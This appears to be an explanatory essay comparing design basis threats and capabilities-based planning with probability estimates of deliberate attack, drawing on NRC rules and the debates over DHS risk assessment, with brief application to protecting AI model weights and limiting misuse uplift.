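# Design Basis Threats and Capabilities-Based Planning as Alternatives to Attack Probabilities

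## What does it mean to plan for an attacker's capabilities instead of the chance of an attack?

A design basis threat, or DBT, is a description of the attackers that a nuclear facility must be able to defend against. A regulator writes it, and the facility's operator chooses guards, barriers and alarms to match. The DBT is one kind of adversary specification, a written description of the attacker a defense must withstand, covering numbers, skills, tools, inside help, money and time. Defenders who work this way decide what an attacker could do and prepare for that, without first estimating how likely an attack is.

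Take the owner of an American nuclear power plant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, that owner must prepare for trained attackers who are willing to die, who may come in several groups, and who may have automatic weapons, explosives and an accomplice on the staff. The rule contains no estimate of how probable such a raid is, and the owner's duty does not shrink if the raid looks improbable. Officials at the regulator and the intelligence agencies told congressional auditors that they knew of no current intelligence pointing to a specific plan against a plant, according to *Nuclear Power Plants*, a Government Accountability Office report of March 2006. The plants had to be ready all the same. (The auditors also noted that the original plan for the attacks of September 11, 2001 had nuclear plants among its possible targets.)

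The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had DBTs in its rules since 1979. Under the standard given in the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, a plant must defend against the described attackers "with high assurance". In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed changing this to "reasonable assurance", on the ground that the two phrases mean the same thing, and dropping the minimum of ten armed responders per plant. It would keep the DBT. The owner's duty therefore depends on the described attacker and the required confidence in stopping that attacker, not on the odds of an attack.

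### Which part of risk drops out

Analysts of terrorism usually divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found that the literature centers on this division. Henry Willis, Andrew Morral and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, gave each of the three words a measurable meaning in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage, given that it happens. Consequence is the damage to expect, in deaths, injuries or money, given that the attack happens and succeeds. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss:

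Risk = P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | attack and damage)

Suppose a nuclear plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being raided each year, one raid in ten would succeed, and a successful raid would kill 5,000 people. Multiplying these numbers gives a risk of half a death a year. If the true chance of a raid is 1 in 100, the risk is five deaths a year, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the risk is one death every 200 years. The plant, its guards and its reactor are the same in all three cases. The risk changes only because the chance of a raid changes, and that is the factor for which the defender has the least evidence.

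An adversary specification removes the attack likelihood, which is the estimated probability that someone attempts an attack of a given kind in a given period. It keeps vulnerability, but only to the specified attacker. Willis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure vulnerability without first asking "vulnerable to what?", and the specification answers that question. The remaining unknown is the conditional probability of success, the probability that an attack succeeds given that the specified attacker attempts it. "High assurance" means that the probability must be low, but it doesn't set a number. An operator can gather evidence on this probability, for instance through a force-on-force exercise, in which a trained team playing the specified adversary stages a mock attack on the real facility.

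The name "design basis threat" (DBT) can mislead, because in RAND's usage a threat exists only when the same person or organization has both intent and capability. A DBT assumes the capability and leaves out the intent and the probability of an attack.

The regulator also still considers the consequences of an attack, but earlier, when it decides who has to meet the specification. The NRC applies its sabotage DBT to power reactors and to the fuel plants that hold the largest quantities of weapons-usable material, and it exempts research reactors. Its 2026 proposal would extend this approach with two exemptions, neither of which depends on how likely an attack is. Spent fuel storage sites separate from a working reactor could no longer have to meet the DBT, because sabotage could do much less harm without a fueled reactor. A reactor owner could avoid most of the physical security rule by showing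 that nothing the described attackers could do would release radiation above set dose limits, even if no guard or plant worker intervened.

Defenders of this approach argue that experts can settle the factors it keeps. An article in NEI Magazine, a trade journal of the nuclear industry, concedes that people may reasonably disagree about the likelihood of an attack on a plant, but holds that engineers should not dispute what could happen if attackers with explosives reached its vital areas. That claim is too strong if it covers every kind of attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that analyses differ on how much damage a large airliner would do to an existing reactor. It also describes a dispute over spent fuel pools. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that a successful attack on one was difficult but possible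 and could start a fire that released large amounts of radioactive material, and the NRC replied that some of the Academy's scenarios were unreasonable. Still, tests and calculations can narrow these disputes because they concern concrete, water and heat, whereas no comparable test exists for whether a group will decide to attack next year.

### Where "design basis" comes from

The phrase "design basis" comes from engineering against accidents and natural hazards. Engineers can't build for every conceivable flood, so they pick one, build the plant to survive it, and call it the design basis flood. They use records of past floods to estimate how often water reaches each height, then choose the height that is as rare as they want. A levee built for the "hundred-year flood" has about a 1 in 100 chance each year of meeting higher water. Nuclear plants are usually designed for much rarer events,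 on the order of once in ten thousand years or less. For many early American reactors, engineers accounted for frequency only roughly. They took the largest earthquake known in the region, assumed it struck close to the site, and designed for that.

Security planners could easily borrow the form of an engineering design basis. Willis and colleagues compare a threat to the load on a structure, and vulnerability to the structure's capacity to bear it. A DBT sets a load, requires the operator to build for it, and places anything heavier "beyond the design basis". But it has no curve showing how often loads of each size occur. Unlike floods, attackers choose when, where and how to strike, and they may choose a site because it is weak, so a record of past attacks does not yield a steady rate as a river gauge does. If New York strengthens its defenses, terrorists may turn to a less protected city.

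The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its design basis threat (DBT) by judging which attacks private guards should be responsible for, rather than by estimating how often attacks occur. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes the DBT as the set of adversary features against which private guards "should reasonably have to defend". After September 11, critics said that deliberately crashing an airliner was a highly plausible way to attack a reactor. The NRC still left aircraft out of the DBT, reasoning that active defense against air attack belongs to the military and other federal bodies. It addressed the danger separately by requiring every plant to plan for large fires and explosions and, from 2009, requiring new reactors to have designs that limit the damage from an airliner's impact.

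A design basis threat (DBT) does not give a frequency of attack, but it is not arbitrary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment* calls the agency's sabotage DBT a "reasonable hypothetical threat" and explains that staff compare it every twelve months with intelligence about what adversaries can do. The word "hypothetical" is accurate because the DBT implies nothing about whether the attackers it describes exist. But "reasonable" is less precise, and deciding what counts as reasonable can bring back a judgment about likelihood.

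### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" means different things in writing about attackers, armies and AI. An attacker's capability is what the attacker can do, such as cutting through a fence in under a minute, bribing an employee or writing new malicious software. A DBT describes this kind of capability. A military force's capability is what one's own side can do, such as shooting down missiles or moving a brigade across an ocean within a month. An AI model's capability is what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or explaining a laboratory procedure.

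In defense planning, "capabilities" covers both what an attacker can do and what one's own forces can do. In threat-based planning, a government sizes and equips its forces against named opponents in particular scenarios. For example, it might assume a North Korean invasion of the South and buy what it would need to win. In capabilities-based planning, it chooses forces based on how any opponent might fight and what its own side must be able to do, without specifying the opponent. US planners adopted this approach in 2001 and later largely moved away from it. Like capabilities-based planning, a DBT names no enemy, but its level of detail about the fight is much closer to that of threat-based planning, because a guard force cannot train against "any opponent".

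In AI security, the attacker's capability is easily confused with the model's. The attacker's capability is skill at breaking in to steal the model's weights, and the model's capability is the reason to try. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An AI laboratory therefore has to guard its weights much as the operator of a fuel plant guards its uranium. RAND has sorted attackers who might steal weights into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It has also set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to thwart the class with the same number.

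Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause serious harm, for example to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The person responsible may simply have an account, with no need to break into anything. The important measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves that person's ability to do the harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses and still give no uplift to a novice who gets no further with it than with a textbook and a search engine. An adversary specification therefore has to describe the person using the model as well as the model itself.

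### How strong, and where to spend

A specification tells an operator how strong to make a particular defense by describing the attackers and equipment it must defeat, but it does not show whether that standard is worth its price. The NRC estimates that its 2026 proposal would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. It describes the protection that would remain in words, as "reasonable assurance". Without an attack likelihood, nobody can estimate the expected loss of lives or dollars from a looser standard and compare it with the savings. Break-even analysis partly gets around this by calculating how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to be worth its cost. A measure that costs $10 million a year and would be certain to prevent a $10 billion loss pays for itself if the attack has more than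 a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The defender then only has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold.

The other decision is how to divide money among defenses. In fiscal year 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security distributed $675 million among 50 urban areas, using a formula that reportedly gave population a weight of nine, infrastructure six and threat information three. Critics complained that the shares did not follow the risk. Willis and colleagues answered that even a perfect measure of risk would not be enough to decide the shares. They argued that if New York faced more risk than Des Moines, Iowa, but a dollar bought more safety in Des Moines, the dollar should go there. Since there were no methods or data to show how much safety each dollar bought, they recommended dividing the money by risk as the next best option.

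Choosing between security measures at one site requires different information from dividing money among sites. In the risk formula, the value of a measure is the likelihood of an attack, times the amount by which the measure lowers the probability that an attack would succeed, times the consequence. An operator comparing two fences at one plant, against one kind of attacker, can ignore the likelihood of an attack because it multiplies both values equally, provided neither fence deters more attackers than the other. A government comparing a fence at a power plant with a scanner at a port must account for that likelihood, since it may differ between the two sites. An adversary specification for each site would set a standard for each but would not determine which should get the next dollar.

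The question is whether describing attackers works better than estimating the likelihood of attack for protecting model weights from theft and AI models from misuse. An AI laboratory deciding how well to guard one set of weights has a problem much like the reactor owner's. A government deciding whether to spend its next million on that laboratory's security, on checks of synthetic DNA orders or on hospital preparedness has a problem more like the one at Homeland Security. Even a very good description of the attacker will give it only part of what it needs to decide.

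## Why are probabilities of deliberate attack hard to estimate and use?

To divide money among sites, a government needs some idea of where attackers will strike. The probabilities of attack are hard to estimate because analysts have little evidence. They are also hard to use because attackers react to defenses, so even a probability that was correct before the government spent its money may be wrong afterwards. Better intelligence makes estimation easier but doesn't solve this second problem.

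### Few attacks and hidden intentions

Suppose a country has run 60 nuclear plants for 50 years without a raid on any of them. That record would be almost certain if the chance of a raid were 1 in 300,000 per plant each year, but it would also have more than a one-in-three chance of occurring if the figure were 1 in 3,000. The record is therefore consistent with both figures, although one is a hundred times the other.

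Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism have so few precedents that past cases offer little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Analysts often have only the judgment of specialists to rely on. Estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, according to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*.

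The committee still saw good uses for risk analysis on narrower questions, such as how likely a particular detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation, which engineers can answer by testing the detector. A group's intentions are harder to estimate because its members hide them, may not have settled them, and may change them after the analyst makes the estimate, and a group that will attack in three years may not exist yet.

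Expert forecasts fill this gap poorly. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, cite a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the finding that experts' probabilities for what nations and political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. But in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, which he and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015), the best volunteers reliably beat chance on geopolitical questions, most of which were settled within a year. Those volunteers learned from frequent feedback, which someone estimating the chance of a raid on a reactor may never get in a whole career.

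A forecasting model can also be accurate but useless. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes an evaluation in which crude models came close to that target using little more than the previous period's events, population size and the presence of mountains. A model that repeats the last period's outcome does well because most countries at peace stay at peace, but it misses every outbreak of conflict, the event a defender most wants to foresee.

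### When attackers react to the defense

Suppose estimation is not a problem because the defender has a good record of past attacks. The defender guards two sites and expects one attack. Site A has a vulnerability of 0.8, and a successful attack there would cause a loss of 100 units. Site B has a vulnerability of 0.5, and a successful attack there would cause a loss of 90. In the past, 90% of attacks were on Site A. The budget can lower the two vulnerabilities by a total of 0.6.

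| Spending | Vulnerability of A, B | Expected loss from an attack on A | Expected loss from an attack on B | Loss predicted from past attacks | Loss if the attacker picks the best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 76.5 | 80 |
| All on A | 0.2, 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Both sites to 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 | 35 | 31.5 | 34.65 | 35 |

Based on past attacks, the defender should spend everything on A, where each unit of vulnerability removed prevents a loss of 90 (0.9 × 100), compared with 9 at B (0.1 × 90). This lowers the predicted loss to 22.5. But an attacker who compares the sites now expects to do 20 units of damage at A and 45 at B, so the attacker moves to B and the expected loss is twice the prediction. Lowering both vulnerabilities to 0.35 gives a higher predicted loss, 34.65, but protects better, because an attacker who picks the best target can then expect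 to do no more than 35 units of damage. The 90% figure accurately described attacks while A was the better target, but the defender needed the probability of an attack on A after the spending, which the spending itself changed.

Compared with putting everything on A, spreading the money raises losses by 12.15 units if attackers keep to their old habits and lowers them by 10 if attackers pick the best target. Spreading is therefore better only if the defender thinks there is more than about a 55% chance that attackers will react by switching to the best target. Some won't, perhaps because they care about one symbolic site or know nothing about the guards.

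In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out general rules for allocating money when risk falls linearly with spending. If the threat is random, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it reduces risk most, but if the attacker is strategic, the defender should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither rule matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk, which Willis and colleagues had recommended to Homeland Security as the next best option.

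Attackers may also learn what the defender expects and choose their attacks accordingly. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five kinds of attack from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking. This attacker skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they may be too hard, and chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might try whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The forecast would then come true even if the defender had ranked the attacks at random.

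Keeping the estimates secret would not be enough, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker must choose between two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded with no defense in place. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from both to 200,000. Since the attacker only wants to succeed, the defender would naturally forecast plan B and put everything into stopping it.

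Now suppose the attacker scouts plan B and learns beforehand whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker carries it out, and a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker turns to A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Defending partly against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

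The chance of plan A is therefore 0 if the attacker can't scout, 0.4 if the attacker can scout B, and 0.3 if the attacker can scout both and prefers A when both would work. The defender may have no way of telling which is true. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense with the smallest worst-case expected loss across these possibilities. Defending only against B has an expected loss of 60,000 lives if the attacker can't scout, but 342,000 if the attacker can scout both plans. Splitting the defense has expected losses of 120,000 and 144,000 in those cases, so it is the robust choice, even though it does worse in the case that looked most likely.

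### When the risk formula ranks targets wrongly

These difficulties also undermine the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008) notes in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula, among other faults, fails to adjust for correlations among the three factors. Multiplying their averages gives the right answer only if the factors do not rise and fall together.

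Suppose site X is short of guards in half of all years. Attackers notice, and in those years the chance of an attack is 0.8 and its chance of success is 0.8. In the other years nobody attacks, and an attack would fail. Averaged over all years, the chance of attack and the chance of success are each 0.4, and their product is 0.16. At site Y both chances are always 0.5, for a product of 0.25. If the consequences are equal, the formula ranks Y as the greater risk. But the actual chance of a successful attack on X, averaged over all years, is 0.32 (half of 0.64), which is higher than Y's 0.25. Attackers who watch for weakness create this kind of correlation between the chance of attack and the chance of success.

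Pooling different kinds of attackers can reverse a ranking too. Brown and Cox invented the following record of past attacks.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row concludes that attack A is four times as likely to succeed. But B works better for both elite and ordinary attackers, and A looks effective only because elite attackers mostly choose it. If the defender strengthened protection against A and everyone switched to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. Brown and Cox don't explain why elite attackers would favor the method that works less often for them, so the example shows that the reversal is possible but not that it is common.

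Specifying the adversary before measuring vulnerability avoids this problem. A defender who had specified elite attackers would compare 50% with 91% and see that B was the weak point. But the conditional probability of success still depends on choices the attacker makes. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the odds of success pass some threshold before striking. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. The specification therefore has to cover patience as well as skill and weapons. A mock attack on an ordinary day may make a site look safer than it is against someone willing to wait for a day when it is more vulnerable.

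### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

Many of these arguments intensified over a real assessment. In 2004 a presidential directive called for a review of biological threats every two years, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. It was a computer tool that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. The tool used an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into successive steps and puts a probability on each branch. Engineers had developed the method for reactor accidents, where the steps are events such as a pump failure. In the DHS tool, experts also supplied probabilities for terrorists' decisions.

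The National Research Council reviewed DHS's risk assessment in 2008. Its committee objected mainly that DHS had treated the choices of intelligent opponents as random events. The committee held that in decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary takes a given course should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also reported mathematical errors and an epidemic model far more detailed than the data could support. DHS had published only relative scores, which hid the size of the risks. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

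The department had seen a draft, and DHS (2008) replied that only one of the alleged errors was real and that it had not affected the results. It said that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend heavily on the event tree, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, since the same department produced both analyses. DHS had a better argument about the experts. The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions beforehand, so their numbers could already reflect an opponent who thinks. According to the department, a committee member had said in a meeting that this was possible.

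In a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues made a general defense of assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks. Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt had polled experts for the department's rebuttal. Ezell and colleagues argue that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist's choice, is conditional on what the person giving it knows at the time. Analysts can therefore assign probabilities to attacks, for instance by comparing how technically difficult they are. The article calls the expected losses calculated from these probabilities a useful first-order indicator of risk.

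Ezell and Andrew Collins added to this defense in a letter answering Brown and Cox. They wrote that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know, that small invented examples do not show that the critics' methods would work at the scale of a national assessment, and that a model can be useful even though all models are wrong. The experts polled for the department had similarly said that no single method solves every problem, and some thought that analyzing terrorism without probabilities would have serious shortcomings.

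Brown, who had sat on the National Research Council's committee, and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They argued that even a well-trained analyst will rank the attacks wrongly if he or she has only the pooled record of elite and ordinary attackers. They also defended the small examples, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim that the formula is a sound guide to spending.

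Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can assign a probability to an attacker's choice. An analyst could estimate one probability that attackers choose site B if site A gets the whole defense budget, and another if the two sites split it. Brown and Cox accept that such modeling is possible, but they object to analysts who instead assign a single probability to each action. The two sides still disagree about whether analysts know enough to estimate these probabilities well for every defense under consideration. Brown and Cox have the stronger case on this question because, as they point out, nobody had ever validated expert judgments of this kind as predictions of terrorism risk.

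### Calculating the attacker's best move

Insurers had already faced this problem. About a year after the attacks of September 11, Gordon Woo, a mathematician who had built a terrorism model for the firm Risk Management Solutions, said the methods used for natural catastrophes were inadequate for terrorism, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Companies increasingly turned to game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what someone else will choose. The analyst writes down what the attacker wants and can do, then calculates which attack would serve the attacker best against each possible defense, instead of asking experts how likely each attack is.

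The National Research Council's committee set out three such models in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its 2008 report. One kept much of the department's event tree but replaced the probability at each terrorist decision with whichever choice would do the most expected damage. Another had three stages:

1. The defender buys defenses, such as a stock of anthrax vaccine, that are too large to hide.
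2. The attacker looks at them and chooses the most damaging attack that the attacker's money and technology allow.
3. The defender limits the damage using whatever it bought earlier. It can hand out vaccine only if it has some.

The analyst solves this backwards, finding the worst attack for each set of defenses and then the set for which that worst attack does the least harm. Officers and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School had used related methods in more than a hundred studies of infrastructure, according to an appendix in the same National Academies report. The committee's third model was a game that also allowed for uncertainty about how much damage each attack would do. In the two-site example, a defender using the three-stage approach would even out the possible losses by lowering A's vulnerability to about 0.33 and B's to about 0.37. The worst loss would then be about 33, slightly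 less than the 35 from making the vulnerabilities equal.

These models need strong assumptions about the attacker. In the three-stage model, the attacker sees the defenses, knows how much damage each attack would do, and wants to maximize exactly what the defender wants to minimize. The committee cited an al-Qaeda training manual as evidence for the last assumption, while allowing that other groups may have other aims. An attacker with other aims will do at most as much damage as one who is trying to do the most. But this guarantee covers only the attacks on the analyst's list and an attacker within the assumed limits of money and skill, so the analyst still has to write an adversary specification and must add a goal to it.

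The guarantee can also be expensive, because a defender who prepares for an all-knowing opponent may spend heavily against an attack that no real group could plan. DHS objected that the government's own sophisticated models could not always predict which biological attack would do the most harm, so terrorists were unlikely to be sure of it either. DHS thought the model should use the consequences that terrorists expect, and the data for that did not exist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) similarly criticizes earlier assessments for concentrating on worst cases and paying little attention to what was known about real adversaries.

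Adversarial risk analysis relaxes these assumptions. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, it differs from standard game theory in not assuming common knowledge, the condition that each side knows the other's aims and options and knows that the other knows them too. The defender instead assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, and uses these to estimate the attacker's likely choice. This is more realistic, but the defender again needs evidence about the attacker's hidden intentions.

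None of this establishes how likely an attack is. The committee advised DHS to delete the step in its event tree that estimated how often terrorists would start an attack, calling it a distraction. Without that step, the model can compare anthrax with smallpox, but it can't compare vaccines with flood walls unless someone judges how often attacks will happen, even if only roughly through break-even analysis. DHS also continued to use probabilities. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says the department's science directorate said it chose among probabilistic analysis, semi-quantitative scoring and other methods depending on the request.

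### Whether better numbers would help guard nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration guards American nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. After September 11, its parent department expanded security until costs were rising unsustainably and the added rules were interfering with the sites' main work. Congress told the agency to ask the National Academies whether quantitative methods, including probabilistic risk assessment, could help it manage security better.

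The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) concluded that such probabilities would not significantly improve the agency's planning, and advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security "at this time". Its reason was that nobody had a comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies that a creative and determined adversary might use, or the probabilities that those strategies would succeed. This doubt also applies when planners specify an adversary instead of estimating the likelihood of attack, because the operator must still estimate the probability that the attack would succeed. The public version of the report leaves out the committee's findings as too sensitive, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind its advice.

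The committee recommended that sites plan for a comprehensive range of plausible attacker capabilities, strategies and tactics, and list specific aims that an attacker might have. Sites should also keep track of what an outsider could learn about them, and use creative exercises to find attacks that their usual assessments missed. It also recommended that the agency study how its guards, barriers and alarms depend on one another and on the outside organizations that would help respond to an attack. The National Research Council called this a "total systems approach", and the committee thought that some techniques from probabilistic risk assessment would be useful for it. Sites would still have to judge likelihood, because they were to use what they learned about an attacker's information to work out the most likely ways of attacking them. The committee thought that no risk method could determine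 how much nuclear security should cost, and it left the government to decide how much risk to accept.

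## How does a nuclear regulator write a design basis threat?

The National Research Council advised American nuclear weapons sites to plan for a range of plausible attackers. A regulator writing a design basis threat (DBT) has to decide which attackers in that range the operator is responsible for defending against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) names the kinds of attack in a short public rule and gives details, such as specific weapons and ammunition, in restricted papers called adversary characteristics documents.

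### The American rule, element by element

The public rule is section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current text, *Purpose and scope* in the government's online edition (eCFR), begins with an armed assault from outside by attackers who may use open violence, stealth or deception. The operator must assume that they can come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, as a mix of groups and individuals, or as individuals through separate entry points. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted this wording in 2007, it explained that a plan able to stop only a single group, or only several smaller groups, would not meet the rule.

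The attackers are well trained, have military skills, and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or places they need to reach. They may also have inside help, either passive helpers who pass on information or active ones who might open a door, disable alarms or join the fighting. The rule sets no number of helpers, because the NRC deleted the word "individual" in 2007. The NRC refused to count police officers or National Guard troops posted at a plant as possible insiders, since they do not work for the operator and cannot enter the protected area unescorted. The operator would have to treat an attacker who had infiltrated such a unit as part of the outside force.

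The attackers' weapons include hand-held automatic guns with silencers and long-range accuracy. The text used to say "up to and including" such guns, which made them the most powerful weapons an operator had to defend against. The NRC cut this to "including" to give itself more freedom in defining the range of weapons. The attackers can also bring any equipment they can carry, including explosives and incapacitating agents, and use land or water vehicles to get close to the plant's vital areas, which contain the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely.

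The rule adds four threats to the armed assault: an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat, and a cyberattack. Attackers may combine either bomb with the assault.

The public text describes the adversary's skills, tools and inside help, but omits the number of attackers, their money and the time they have to prepare. It gives the least detail on hackers, whose entire description is "A cyber attack", while the armed raiders get a paragraph of attributes.

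### Sabotage and theft

The rule contains two DBTs. One covers radiological sabotage, which means deliberate damage to a site that could expose the public to radiation. The other covers theft or diversion of weapons-usable material above roughly five kilograms of highly enriched uranium or two kilograms of plutonium. Power reactors have to meet only the sabotage DBT. Category I fuel facilities, which handle material above those amounts, have to meet both.

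The NRC does not ask reactors to guard against theft, because used fuel is so bulky, hot and radioactive that thieves would struggle to take it away. It extended this reasoning in 2005 to the Catawba plant, whose owner wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. The assemblies held enough plutonium for the theft DBT to apply legally, but the NRC waived several of the requirements because each assembly was more than 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6% plutonium. It also turned down two commenters who wanted research reactors with large stocks of highly enriched uranium to meet the theft DBT, replying that most research reactors hold little nuclear material, in forms that are hard to handle or disperse.

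The public wording of the two DBTs is almost identical, but the restricted details differ, and the theft DBT is more demanding, according to the Government Accountability Office's 2006 review, *Nuclear Power Plants*. NRC officials told the auditors this was because stolen bomb material could do much more harm than a damaged reactor, and because thieves have to get out as well as in, whereas saboteurs willing to die only have to reach their target.

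The need to escape is a good reason to assume more capable attackers. The greater harm is a weaker reason, because it doesn't make attackers better armed. It might attract better-armed groups, but that is a judgment about likelihood. Gregory Jaczko, one of the NRC's five commissioners, argued that the attackers' numbers and abilities should generally be the same in both DBTs, and that any differences should come from the attackers' goals. His comments are in the commissioners' voting record, NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007).

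### From intelligence to a described attacker

Most terrorist attacks have happened outside the United States, and few have been on guarded sites. The NRC's threat analysts therefore have to decide which foreign examples matter for an American reactor. In 1999 they began developing a screening procedure, which they used when the NRC revised the DBT after September 11. They first discard abilities that the DBT already covers or that a foreign army is more likely to have than a terrorist group. For each remaining ability, they consider:

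- what sort of group has shown it;
- whether it appeared in a stable country or in one with a civil war;
- how often attackers have used it and how easily others could get it;
- whether the target was guarded as well as a nuclear plant is, or was an easier one, such as the Moscow theater that Chechen rebels seized in 2002.

These questions are partly about likelihood, although the analysts ask them about each ability and not about an attack as a whole. Likelihood also affected how many attackers the staff recommended including. They compiled statistics on hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare very large ones, and chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger force because the authorities would be more likely to detect it before it struck.

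The statistics also depended on how analysts counted attacks. Nineteen men carried out the September 11 attacks, and several commenters wanted plants to prepare for a similar number of attackers. The NRC replied that the government's annual terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. NRC staff concluded that several cells like those would not necessarily converge on a single plant.

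NRC staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. They do not try to describe the worst possible attack because, the NRC argued, "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived".

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBT and to consider twelve factors in doing so.

| Factor | What the NRC did in its 2007 rule |
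|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Cited them as a reason for adding several groups, several entry points and attackers willing to die |
| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyberattack and kept incapacitating agents |
| Several coordinated teams with many members | Added several groups to the sabotage DBT and kept the number of attackers secret |
| Help from several employees | Removed the word that implied a single insider |
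| Suicide attacks | Added "willing to kill or be killed" |
| Threats by water and air | Added boats and boat bombs, left out air attack |
| Large explosives and other modern weapons | Loosened the wording on weapons and added boat bombs |
| Attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant | Added knowledge of which equipment to target |
| Fires, especially long ones | Treated fire as a result of attacks and relied on separate orders |
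| Attacks on spent fuel shipments by several large teams | Relied on a separate order and planned another rule |
| Emergency planning around the site | Dealt with it outside the DBT |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate theft DBT |

The NRC pointed out that Congress had only required it to consider the factors, not to write them into the rule.

The NRC then limits the DBT to what private guards can reasonably be expected to face. In 2003 it called this the "largest reasonable threat" under existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law generally restricts private guards to weapons available to civilians, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to require them to defeat attackers whom only military weapons could stop. Some commenters replied that the government should take over guarding nuclear plants. The NRC said it had no authority to do this, and that dividing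 a plant's staff between two chains of command could make the reactor less safe during an attack.

### International guidance and the British version

Other governments can follow similar steps set out in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A government first assesses the threats to its nuclear and other radioactive material, including threats to computers. It then expresses the results as a DBT or, generally for less dangerous material, as a representative threat statement.

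An earlier IAEA guide, from 2009, divided the writing of a DBT into three steps. First, the government screens its threat assessment for adversaries with the motive, intention and ability to attack its nuclear sites. This involves some judgment of likelihood, because it requires a view of who might want to attack. Then the government turns what it knows about those particular adversaries into a general set of attributes. Finally, it adjusts the attributes to account for policy considerations other than the threat.

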